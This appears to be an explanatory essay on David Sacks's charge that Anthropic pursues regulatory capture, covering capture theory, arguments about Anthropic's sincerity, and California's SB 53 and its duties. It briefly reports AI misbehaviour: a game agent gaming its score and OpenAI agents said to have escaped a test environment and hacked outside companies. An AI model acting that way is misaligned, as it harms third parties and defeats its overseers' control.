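# Responses to David Sacks's charge that Anthropic practises regulatory capture

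## What Sacks alleged and what regulatory capture means

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to win laws that hurt startups. He called this "regulatory capture", the usual term for a regulator or rule that comes to serve the firms it should restrain, most often the established ones. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google. It also argues in public for safety rules on the most capable AI systems, which would apply to Anthropic itself and, if Sacks is right, benefit it. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that a year later Sacks was objecting to a draft federal bill that he described as "Anthropic-written".

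### The speech and the reply

Sacks was answering a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. Clark published the text in his newsletter on Monday 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). It begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the creatures are still there when the light goes on. He said people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that some were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public otherwise.

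The technical argument behind Clark's imagery is fairly familiar. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They add computing power and data, new abilities appear, and nobody can fully explain the result. Clark pointed to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before and which showed more signs of "situational awareness", meaning that it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. He also recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, where he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, both worked at the time. They had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat never finished the race because it kept returning to the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on the way. Clark saw no difference in kind between that boat and a language model trained on a confusing measure of helpfulness. He also worried that AI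 tools had started to write parts of the code for their own successors. He described himself as optimistic about the technology and the chances of controlling it, but also "deeply afraid".

Clark proposed little specific policy, and no agency, licence or particular bill. He wanted people in AI to spend less time pressing their own theories of how things might go wrong and more time listening to others, including labour groups and religious leaders. He then told the public what to demand from companies like his, saying "force us" each time: economic data if they feared for jobs, monitoring and data on mental health and child safety, and published details about misaligned systems (those whose goals differ from what their developers intended).

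One passage fits Sacks's reading better. Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and he wanted transparency rules in place before such a crisis. Someone who already suspected Anthropic of exploiting alarm could take that for a plan. But Clark asked only for disclosure, and the rules would bind Anthropic first.

Sacks replied on X the next day, quoting Clark's post. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said "is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the president on AI and served in the White House as a special government employee, a status for temporary appointees.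 Gizmodo noted that he posted from his personal account, so the charge was not a formal act of the administration.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks's reply, which said the real issue was that Anthropic wanted to "backdoor Woke AI" and other rules through Democratic-led states such as California. Sacks's October posts therefore contain two accusations, one of regulatory capture and one of pushing an ideology. Only the first concerns competition, because a company could push its politics through state legislatures and lose money by it.

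The state law at the centre of the dispute was SB 53, which California adopted in 2025. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but its full requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks objected to Anthropic's endorsement of the law and to the company's earlier opposition to a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

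Amodei published a long statement, and many people outside the two camps also responded. Hoffman, an investor who said his firm, Greylock, has put money into Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), supported the company. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, sided with Sacks. Other responses came from safety researchers, policy analysts, writers who follow AI risk closely, and journalists, including the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2025) in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

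Sacks left his post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, Reuters reported. He repeated the charge that August, and Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, explained the alleged mechanism more fully than the original post had. According to the charge, Anthropic exploits fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily comply with, and those rules then remove competition from startups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

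### What economists mean by capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler described this mechanism in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*. He attacked the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public, arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Firms want to use the state's power to compel, which they lack themselves. Stigler listed four things they seek: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products (butter producers want to suppress margarine), and fixed prices.

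Stigler argued that an industry would prefer rules to cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it, whereas a barrier keeps them out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since the board was created in 1938. From such cases he hypothesised that any industry with enough political power to use the state "will seek to control entry". Sacks relies on this part of the theory.

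Stigler also described limits on what firms can get from regulation. One is that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. When the United States rationed cheap imported oil among its refineries in 1959, the smallest received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. He therefore expected to find favourable treatment of small firms even in regulation that an industry had acquired for itself. This matters for SB 53 because an exemption for startups counts against the claim that a law harms them, but does not show that the law's larger supporters had no commercial motive.

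Stigler's theory has weaknesses that also affect any attempt to apply it to Anthropic. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that he exaggerated, because businesses often fight costly rules and lose. Their criticism of his evidence matters more here. Stigler found that states with short rail hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, set tighter weight limits on trucks, and he attributed this to the railroads' influence. But states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer of them. Sensible legislators could therefore have set the same limits without any pressure from the railroads. Showing that a rule benefits a company is some evidence of capture, but not enough to prove it.

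Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflict without showing that they do, though a rule can serve both. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, says in remarks summarised by the blog Conversable Economist (2022) that a rule can do good on balance and still weaken competition. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators. After the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer, many small banks left the business. Few people would conclude from the drug example alone that drug companies wrote the safety rules.

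Definitions of regulatory capture vary in breadth. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), has used the word for the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Under that definition, Anthropic practises capture whenever a legislator listens to it, and so does every company that lobbies against a bill. In 2024, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, proposed a more demanding test, in which a policy must go against the public interest and industry influence must have caused it. Influence that leads to a good law is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators devised on their own. This definition is more useful because it leaves open whether the charge against Anthropic is true.

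Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 and found that most feared companies would obtain weak rules or none, the opposite of what Sacks describes. Only three mentioned the use of regulation against competitors. One of them thought that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered in a business of "billion-dollar training runs". Another said that AI developers were not seeking such barriers because they had yet to sell their products successfully. The second reason no longer holds, since by August 2026 Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. The first still applies to startups that would train frontier models, but much less to those that build smaller ones.

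AI may still be prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* names three conditions that favour it: rapid innovation, resources concentrated in a few firms, and regulators who know less than the companies they oversee and so rely on them for expertise. AI meets all three. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's behaviour is unusual for its industry.

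### Sincerity and gain are separate questions

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered the analogy that best fits the Anthropic dispute. He observed that Baptists supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they wanted the legal competition shut for a day. Both groups could get what they wanted without deceiving or even speaking to each other.

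In 1999, Yandle returned to the idea in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* and explained how to find the bootlegger in the details of a rule. A Baptist might favour a ban on drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would not, because he needs customers. Yandle's clues include stricter standards for new plants than for old ones and "grandfather" clauses that exempt existing firms. The Clean Air Act of 1977 required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal, which pleased both environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal.

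Yandle's two groups are distinct, but Sacks accuses a single company of playing both parts. In the debates over the Kyoto climate agreement, Yandle noticed bootleggers in "Baptist costumes", such as the corn growers who took up the cause of global warming when their ethanol subsidy came under threat. Whether Anthropic is wearing such a costume depends on what it believes, but its beliefs would not show whether it profits from regulation. Rules to protect the northern spotted owl, for example, restricted logging on 320,000 acres owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser, but they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings in 1992 rose 81 percent, and they would have risen just as much if all its directors had sincerely wanted to protect the owl.

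So a company can believe its warnings and still gain from the rule it supports. A cynical company can also gain nothing, if legislators rewrite the bill or the rule costs it as much as it costs its rivals. Since October 2025, people on both sides have often confused the question of whether Anthropic is sincere with the question of whether it benefits. Defenders cite its sincerity as proof that it seeks no advantage, and critics cite its advantage as proof that it is insincere.

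### Four claims in two sentences

Sacks's post makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Sacks claims that the fear is insincere. "Fear-mongering" could also describe honest exaggeration, but "sophisticated strategy" makes that reading unlikely. Insincerity would affect how far legislators should trust Anthropic, but it is not part of the test that Wei and colleagues propose, which concerns what a policy does and who brought it about. By that test, a company that raised a false alarm in good faith could capture a regulator as thoroughly as one that lied.

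Sacks claims that Anthropic is "principally responsible" for the state laws. This is a strong causal claim, since it ranks the company above the legislators who wrote the bills and everyone else who campaigned for them. Establishing it would require evidence that the states would have passed fewer or weaker laws without Anthropic, which an endorsement does not provide.

The claim that those laws damage startups is the easiest of the four to check against a statute, because it depends on who must comply and how much compliance costs. But damage to startups would not by itself meet the public-interest half of the test, since Peltzman's examples show that a rule can burden small firms and still be worth having.

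Sacks did not say in October 2025 that Anthropic benefits, but his use of the word "capture" makes sense only if it does. Hobbling startups is only one way Anthropic could gain. A former congressional staffer described another to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law, spends little more than before, and forces its competitors to meet the same standard. Such a rule could exempt every startup in California and still help Anthropic, provided that OpenAI, Google or Meta had to change more than Anthropic did to comply.

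## Does Anthropic believe its warnings, and what moves its accusers?

Several people who answered Sacks on X addressed whether Clark had meant what he said. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their replies in *AI #138 Part 2*, an issue of his AI newsletter. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote, "It's obvious they are sincere". Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark was "simply being sincere". Mowshowitz agreed with them and added that Sacks must have known his charge was false.

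Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that nobody would publish an essay that sounds so "batshit to normies" without believing it. Besides the creatures in the dark bedroom, Clark had described a factory in which a newly made hammer announces, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" A company that only wanted tighter rules for its rivals could have asked for them in more sober language. Economists would call the essay a costly signal, an act that reveals something about a person's beliefs because a faker would lose too much by copying it.

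The essay probably hurt Clark less than this implies. The reaction at The Curve was "universally positive", according to Mowshowitz, who attended. That audience did not find it very strange, and it may have helped Anthropic with researchers it would like to hire. The harm came later, when a White House adviser attacked the company in public. Mowshowitz, who largely sympathises with Anthropic, thinks it has sometimes annoyed the White House more than it needed to, which a firm with a sophisticated political strategy would presumably avoid. All this is decent evidence that the technology frightens Clark, but much weaker evidence of why Anthropic supports a given bill, since he could be frightened and still notice which rules would suit the company.

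OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic gives Roon's word less extra weight than it might seem to, because some people at OpenAI and other rivals share the fear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. If the fear were only Anthropic's sales technique, its competitors' staff would have little reason to endorse it. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's language, and all four companies could probably afford to comply with rules that would keep newcomers out. The petition is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger, but only weak evidence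 against the idea that the leading labs as a group might profit from it.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, said that after many years of "weighing corporate BS" he thought Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also explained how Sacks and Clark could disagree in good faith. Sacks sees gradual progress in a competitive market, with AI that contributes to scientific discoveries but still stumbles over simple tasks. Clark, who works close to some of the leading researchers, thinks AI may learn to improve itself, which could sharply speed up progress. Those expectations would lead them to disagree about regulation even if neither had money at stake.

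Reid Hoffman's defence carries less weight, because his firm has invested in Anthropic and gains if people trust the company. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a post in which he called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He also credited Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but not Musk's xAI, with trying to deploy AI safely. He wrote that other labs had made choices that disregarded safety, and mentioned bots that "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Hoffman replied that Sacks had evidently not read the post. Nobody in this exchange offered evidence about what Anthropic believes.

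### Would a company that believed its warnings shut down?

The venture capitalist Keith Rabois said that a company that believed its warnings would shut down. Some campaigners who fear AI far more than he does call for something similar. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier development, says that every employee of a frontier AI company should quit and that "influencing from within" is no excuse. But Elmore accuses those employees of doing wrong, whereas Rabois infers that Anthropic does not believe its warnings.

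Anthropic has had an answer to this since its founding. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the founders held that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded companies are at the frontier, so such companies should be there. They also held that these companies could then compete on safety and push their rivals to raise their standards. Anyone who fears powerful AI and accepts the first claim has a reason to keep Anthropic open, since closing it would leave the frontier to developers who worry less. Rabois's inference therefore fails, because Anthropic would stay open whether it was sincere or cynical.

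This answer is convenient, which is a reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz urges "extreme suspicion" of the argument that someone worse would otherwise do the job, and he reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, often hears colleagues use it. Mowshowitz still considers alignment research at Anthropic "fine" and other jobs there defensible under certain conditions. The suspicion has become more reasonable as Anthropic's valuation has grown. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion the following February, according to Dubach, who thinks the founders' hope of raising rivals' standards now conflicts with what the company has become. The more Anthropic's owners and staff would lose by stopping, the easier they will find it to believe, perhaps sincerely, that stopping would do no good.

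In September 2026 Sacks made a better version of the demand. Amodei had just published an essay saying that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted that line and called him the most annoying chief executive in the country. Amodei wanted the government to exempt his company and its competitors from antitrust law so that they could discuss how to slow down. Altman and Musk backed his call, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Musk had taken Sacks's side eleven months earlier.

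Sacks told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. The easiest way not to build superintelligence, he wrote, "is for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told them to stop pretending antitrust law had to give way "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. If they insisted on their own framework, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). He told Bloomberg that making safe products was a basic duty that the companies seemed to be bargaining over, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026).

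Sacks, unlike Rabois, was asking for joint action. The difference matters because the labs face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. If there are two labs, each would most like to keep racing while the other slows down, and would least like to slow down alone, but both would rather slow down together than race together. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. A lab in this position can sincerely want everyone to slow down, refuse to go first, and ask the government to enforce a bargain, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

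Sacks could reply that a few companies do not need a government to reach an agreement. He regards OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, and firms that watch each other for years can sometimes maintain an agreement without outside enforcement. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. A lab can evidently stop alone for a while, since Axios reports that OpenAI had paused its training that summer after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

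Still, Sacks was too quick to dismiss the legal problem. Felstead (2026) had warned in Lawfare in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. About a week after Sacks's post, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. The suit may fail, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but the risk of a lawsuit was real. A private deal between American labs also would not bind the Chinese developers whose open-weight models, as Axios notes, are closing the gap.

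A joint slowdown is also a poor test of sincerity, because an insincere company might join one for the money. Companies that agree to spend less on training keep more of their revenue. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Stopping alone would be strong evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, but Anthropic would lose its business and its rivals would keep racing.

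A fairer test would be whether Anthropic supports measures that cost it money without giving another lab the lead, such as rules that burden the largest developers more than small ones. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Readers can check that claim against the bills without guessing what he feels.

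Even if a company cannot easily close, its employees can quit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his departure set off the new push for AI legislation. Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), and he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Someone could stage a resignation. But if staying at Anthropic shows that employees do not believe their warnings, and leaving shows that they are part of a plot, then neither choice could count in their favour.

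### Sincere, and still at fault

Liron Shapira, who comments on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but still calls the company's mission hypocritical. In a debate that Albergotti described, he accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", which seems to mean making the problem look easier to solve than it is. If a company so concerned about safety builds AI, he said, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Shapira thinks Anthropic's existence reassures people, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint that the company frightens them.

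Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said in a debate with Shapira that Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but should approach government differently. He wanted it to say that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Axios reports that in June 2026 it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development. It also kept building AI. Quartz described another of Amodei's essays as a "positioning statement" in which a billionaire begs society to restrain a technology that his own company is racing to develop. This is a fair complaint about Anthropic's conduct, but it does not support the claim of fear-mongering, because hypocrites in this sense believe what they say and fail to act on it.

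Jeffrey Emanuel, another commentator, thinks Anthropic's motive is irrelevant because the effect is the same either way. On the narrow question of capture he is largely right, as Weyerhaeuser's windfall from the owl rules suggests. But his position drops half of Sacks's charge, the claim about motive, and it still needs proof of the effect. Motive also has some practical importance, because legislators rely on Anthropic for information about its own models and need to know whether it would tell them something that hurt its business.

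Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, accused the safety movement of ideology more than greed. Nolan reports that he described an "AI safety industrial complex", traditionally allied with the left and angry over lost influence, that was using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". In a longer post that Mowshowitz quotes, Krishnan granted that safety organisations employ clever people who do good technical work, but said they filter the evidence. He asked how many of their staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, why most of the money for forecasting AI timelines comes from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, and how often the forecasters talk to people who sell or use AI. He imagined someone in 1997 studying PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, and deciding that search threatened mankind.

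Ó hÉigeartaigh had found Sacks's post irritating but conceded a good deal to Krishnan. He wrote that parts of the safety movement had at times been too fixed on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that forecasting had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise. He thought Krishnan was right to recommend Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as a "normal technology", and said he had cited them in his last two papers. He agreed that safety advocates had lobbied and had influenced the previous administration in particular, perhaps too much in some people's view. He also partly sympathised with Krishnan on open-source models, because he could not say at what point a model would become too powerful to release.

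Mowshowitz conceded less. He replied that Open Philanthropy pays for forecasts because hardly anyone else will, and that it had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a benchmark. He added that almost nobody raised alarms about search engines in 1997, whereas many people have raised them about AI, some long before the technology arrived. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave researchers much lower estimates of the danger from AI than his own. Mowshowitz thinks they are wrong, but admits that their estimates have to count against his view, because he would have loudly publicized the opposite result.

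Sacks has also criticised Open Philanthropy's funding. The organisation told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential along with "some unprecedented risks", and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. If Krishnan is right that safety advocates share an ideology and select evidence to fit it, then they believe their own warnings, which makes deliberate fear-mongering less likely. A sincere movement could still give legislators a distorted picture. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's concessions concern safety advocates in general and do not show that Anthropic sought a commercial advantage or caused the state laws.

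### The accusers' own interests

Ó hÉigeartaigh also directed the charge at Anthropic's accusers. He wrote that a handful of business associates of the investor Peter Thiel, together with executives from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the data company Scale AI, held "every key AI position" in the US government and lectured others about regulatory capture from there. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* made a similar argument about Sacks himself. In July 2025 his venture firm, Craft Ventures, joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. The press release mentioned that a White House AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130 days a year that his temporary status allowed him to work for the government.

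Sacks and Craft said they had sold large parts of their AI and crypto holdings, and Gizmodo does not show that Sacks steered a contract to Vultron or anyone else. A government full of investors makes capture more likely, but under the test proposed by Wei and colleagues, capture also requires a harmful policy. Sacks's possible gains are no more proof of insincerity than Anthropic's are.

Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, so he has a reason to call rules on AI harmful, and readers should not accept "principally responsible" on his authority alone. But his charge also includes claims that anyone can check, such as what a statute requires and who campaigned for it. Those claims could be true even if he made them to protect his investments. Even if investors had captured one part of government, Anthropic could have captured another, and the two could push policy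 in opposite directions.

Mowshowitz thinks Sacks wanted to make AI regulation a partisan issue, so that Republicans would reject it because their opponents favoured it. He writes that polls show almost no partisan split over regulation, and that many of Trump's supporters are very worried about AI. Sacks's remarks about "Woke AI" and about Hoffman's attacks on Trump fit that reading. Mowshowitz also says that a week before the post Sacks had praised SB 53 as a good candidate for a national framework, which is odd if he thought a law Anthropic supported was ruining startups.

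This argument has the same flaw as the charge it answers, because Mowshowitz knows no more about Sacks's motives than Sacks knows about Clark's. Yet he says that Sacks was lying and wanted no rules on AI. Sacks's later statements fit that poorly. In September 2026 he sided with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said that AI companies might face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe products. He also called transparency and audit standards a good idea, 凤凰网 reports, provided the auditors were independent of the companies. He may have changed his mind in the intervening eleven months, or he may never have held the position Mowshowitz attributed to him.

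TechCrunch reported that AI safety groups saw the charge as an attempt to intimidate them. An accusation from a White House adviser can scare a small non-profit, whatever he intends. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of the company, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and noted that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had presented itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", and Nolan reports that Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". The approval is some evidence against a campaign to punish Anthropic, but it does little to answer the safety groups, most of which have no product for the government to approve. If they are right about his purpose, he seriously abused his position, but what he said about Anthropic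 could still be true.

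## Did Anthropic drive the state laws, and do they burden startups?

Whatever Sacks's motives, anyone can use California's legislative record to check his claims that Anthropic is "principally responsible" for the state laws and that those laws damage startups.

### Anthropic and the California bills

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that took about 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, developers would have needed safety protocols before training, including a way to shut the whole system down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first offence could have cost up to 10 percent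 of what the developer had spent on computing power for the model.

Anthropic asked Wiener to soften this bill by dropping a proposed state agency and stopping the attorney general from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. A company that wanted rules only a rich laboratory could meet should have liked the bill as it was. Wiener made several changes. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

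Some safety advocates accuse Anthropic of weakening regulation, the opposite of Sacks's charge, and SB 1047 is their best evidence. Mowshowitz writes that the company "demanded it be weakened quite a bit" and even then did not endorse it. He adds that Anthropic has mostly been "deeply disappointing" to people trying to pass bills, especially in the states. A company can weaken a bill in ways that suit it, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic was disinterested, but it does make it unlikely that Anthropic wrote the bill that started the dispute.

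After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models, and Wiener built SB 53 around their recommendations. In California a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it to legislators and campaign for it. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups also supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

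Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, eight months after Wiener introduced it. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed the bill three weeks later. He had vetoed the previous bill, so support from a leading developer may have made this one easier to sign. Sacks could fairly count that as influence, though it would make Anthropic only one of the causes of a single state law.

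In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which answered Sacks a week after his post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies. That exemption protects startups, and it is the only provision Anthropic is known to have suggested.

Opponents changed SB 53 more than Anthropic did. To meet their concerns, the committee reports, legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) asked for more detailed disclosure of safety tests and for regulators who could update the rules, but it got neither.

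Sacks's supporters might point to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group. Anthropic has since announced that he will join it as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. That is a good reason to reread the group's report with some suspicion. But the report cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, the kind Anthropic had proposed.

When Wiener defended Anthropic in October 2025, Sacks took it as proof that the two were working together. They did work together on SB 53, at least in that Anthropic backed the bill and contributed to it. But a legislator would defend a company that had just supported his bill whether or not the company had given him the idea, and Wiener was writing such bills before Anthropic endorsed any. Mowshowitz says Anthropic "had nothing to do with the origin of these bills". He cannot know about every private conversation,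 but the order of events supports his claim.

Sacks has a better case on the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic lobbied against and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium could have blocked SB 53 along with state AI laws that Anthropic dislikes, so Anthropic shares some responsibility for leaving the states free to pass them. The size of its share is hard to judge. Amodei notes that many other organisations opposed the moratorium, and one company is unlikely to have persuaded 99 senators alone. But senators often abandon a measure together once it is clearly losing, so the final margin is weak evidence of who persuaded the first senators to oppose it.

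The state "frenzy" also covers much more than frontier safety. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) lists new laws on pornographic deepfakes, companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic would oppose most pending state bills if asked, and SB 53 is the only one he remembers it endorsing outright. He also read AB 1064, a child-safety bill that Newsom vetoed, and concluded that the industry lobbyists were probably right about it. Its definition of a companion chatbot seemed to cover ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and it required that they not be "foreseeably capable" of flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. That may be impossible, so the bill could have hurt startups.

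Mowshowitz's report that Sacks had praised SB 53 shortly before attacking Anthropic remains unconfirmed. On the *All-In* podcast of 3 October 2025, transcribed in Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Sacks called the trend in the states "very concerning" and was already speaking of a "regulatory frenzy". He granted that SB 53 was less burdensome and intrusive than SB 1047, but found the risks companies must report under it "quite nebulous". He may have praised the bill more warmly at another time, but these remarks are faint praise at most and are not enough to show that he changed his position.

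### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting any companies that control it or that it controls. The duties below come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

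| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
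| Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
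| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law requires a large developer to say how it handles such risks and then do what it said, but it sets no safety standard that models must meet.

Amodei was wrong to write that SB 53 "is written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M". A smaller company that trains a frontier model is exempt from the expensive duties and all the civil penalties, but it still has the first four duties in the table.

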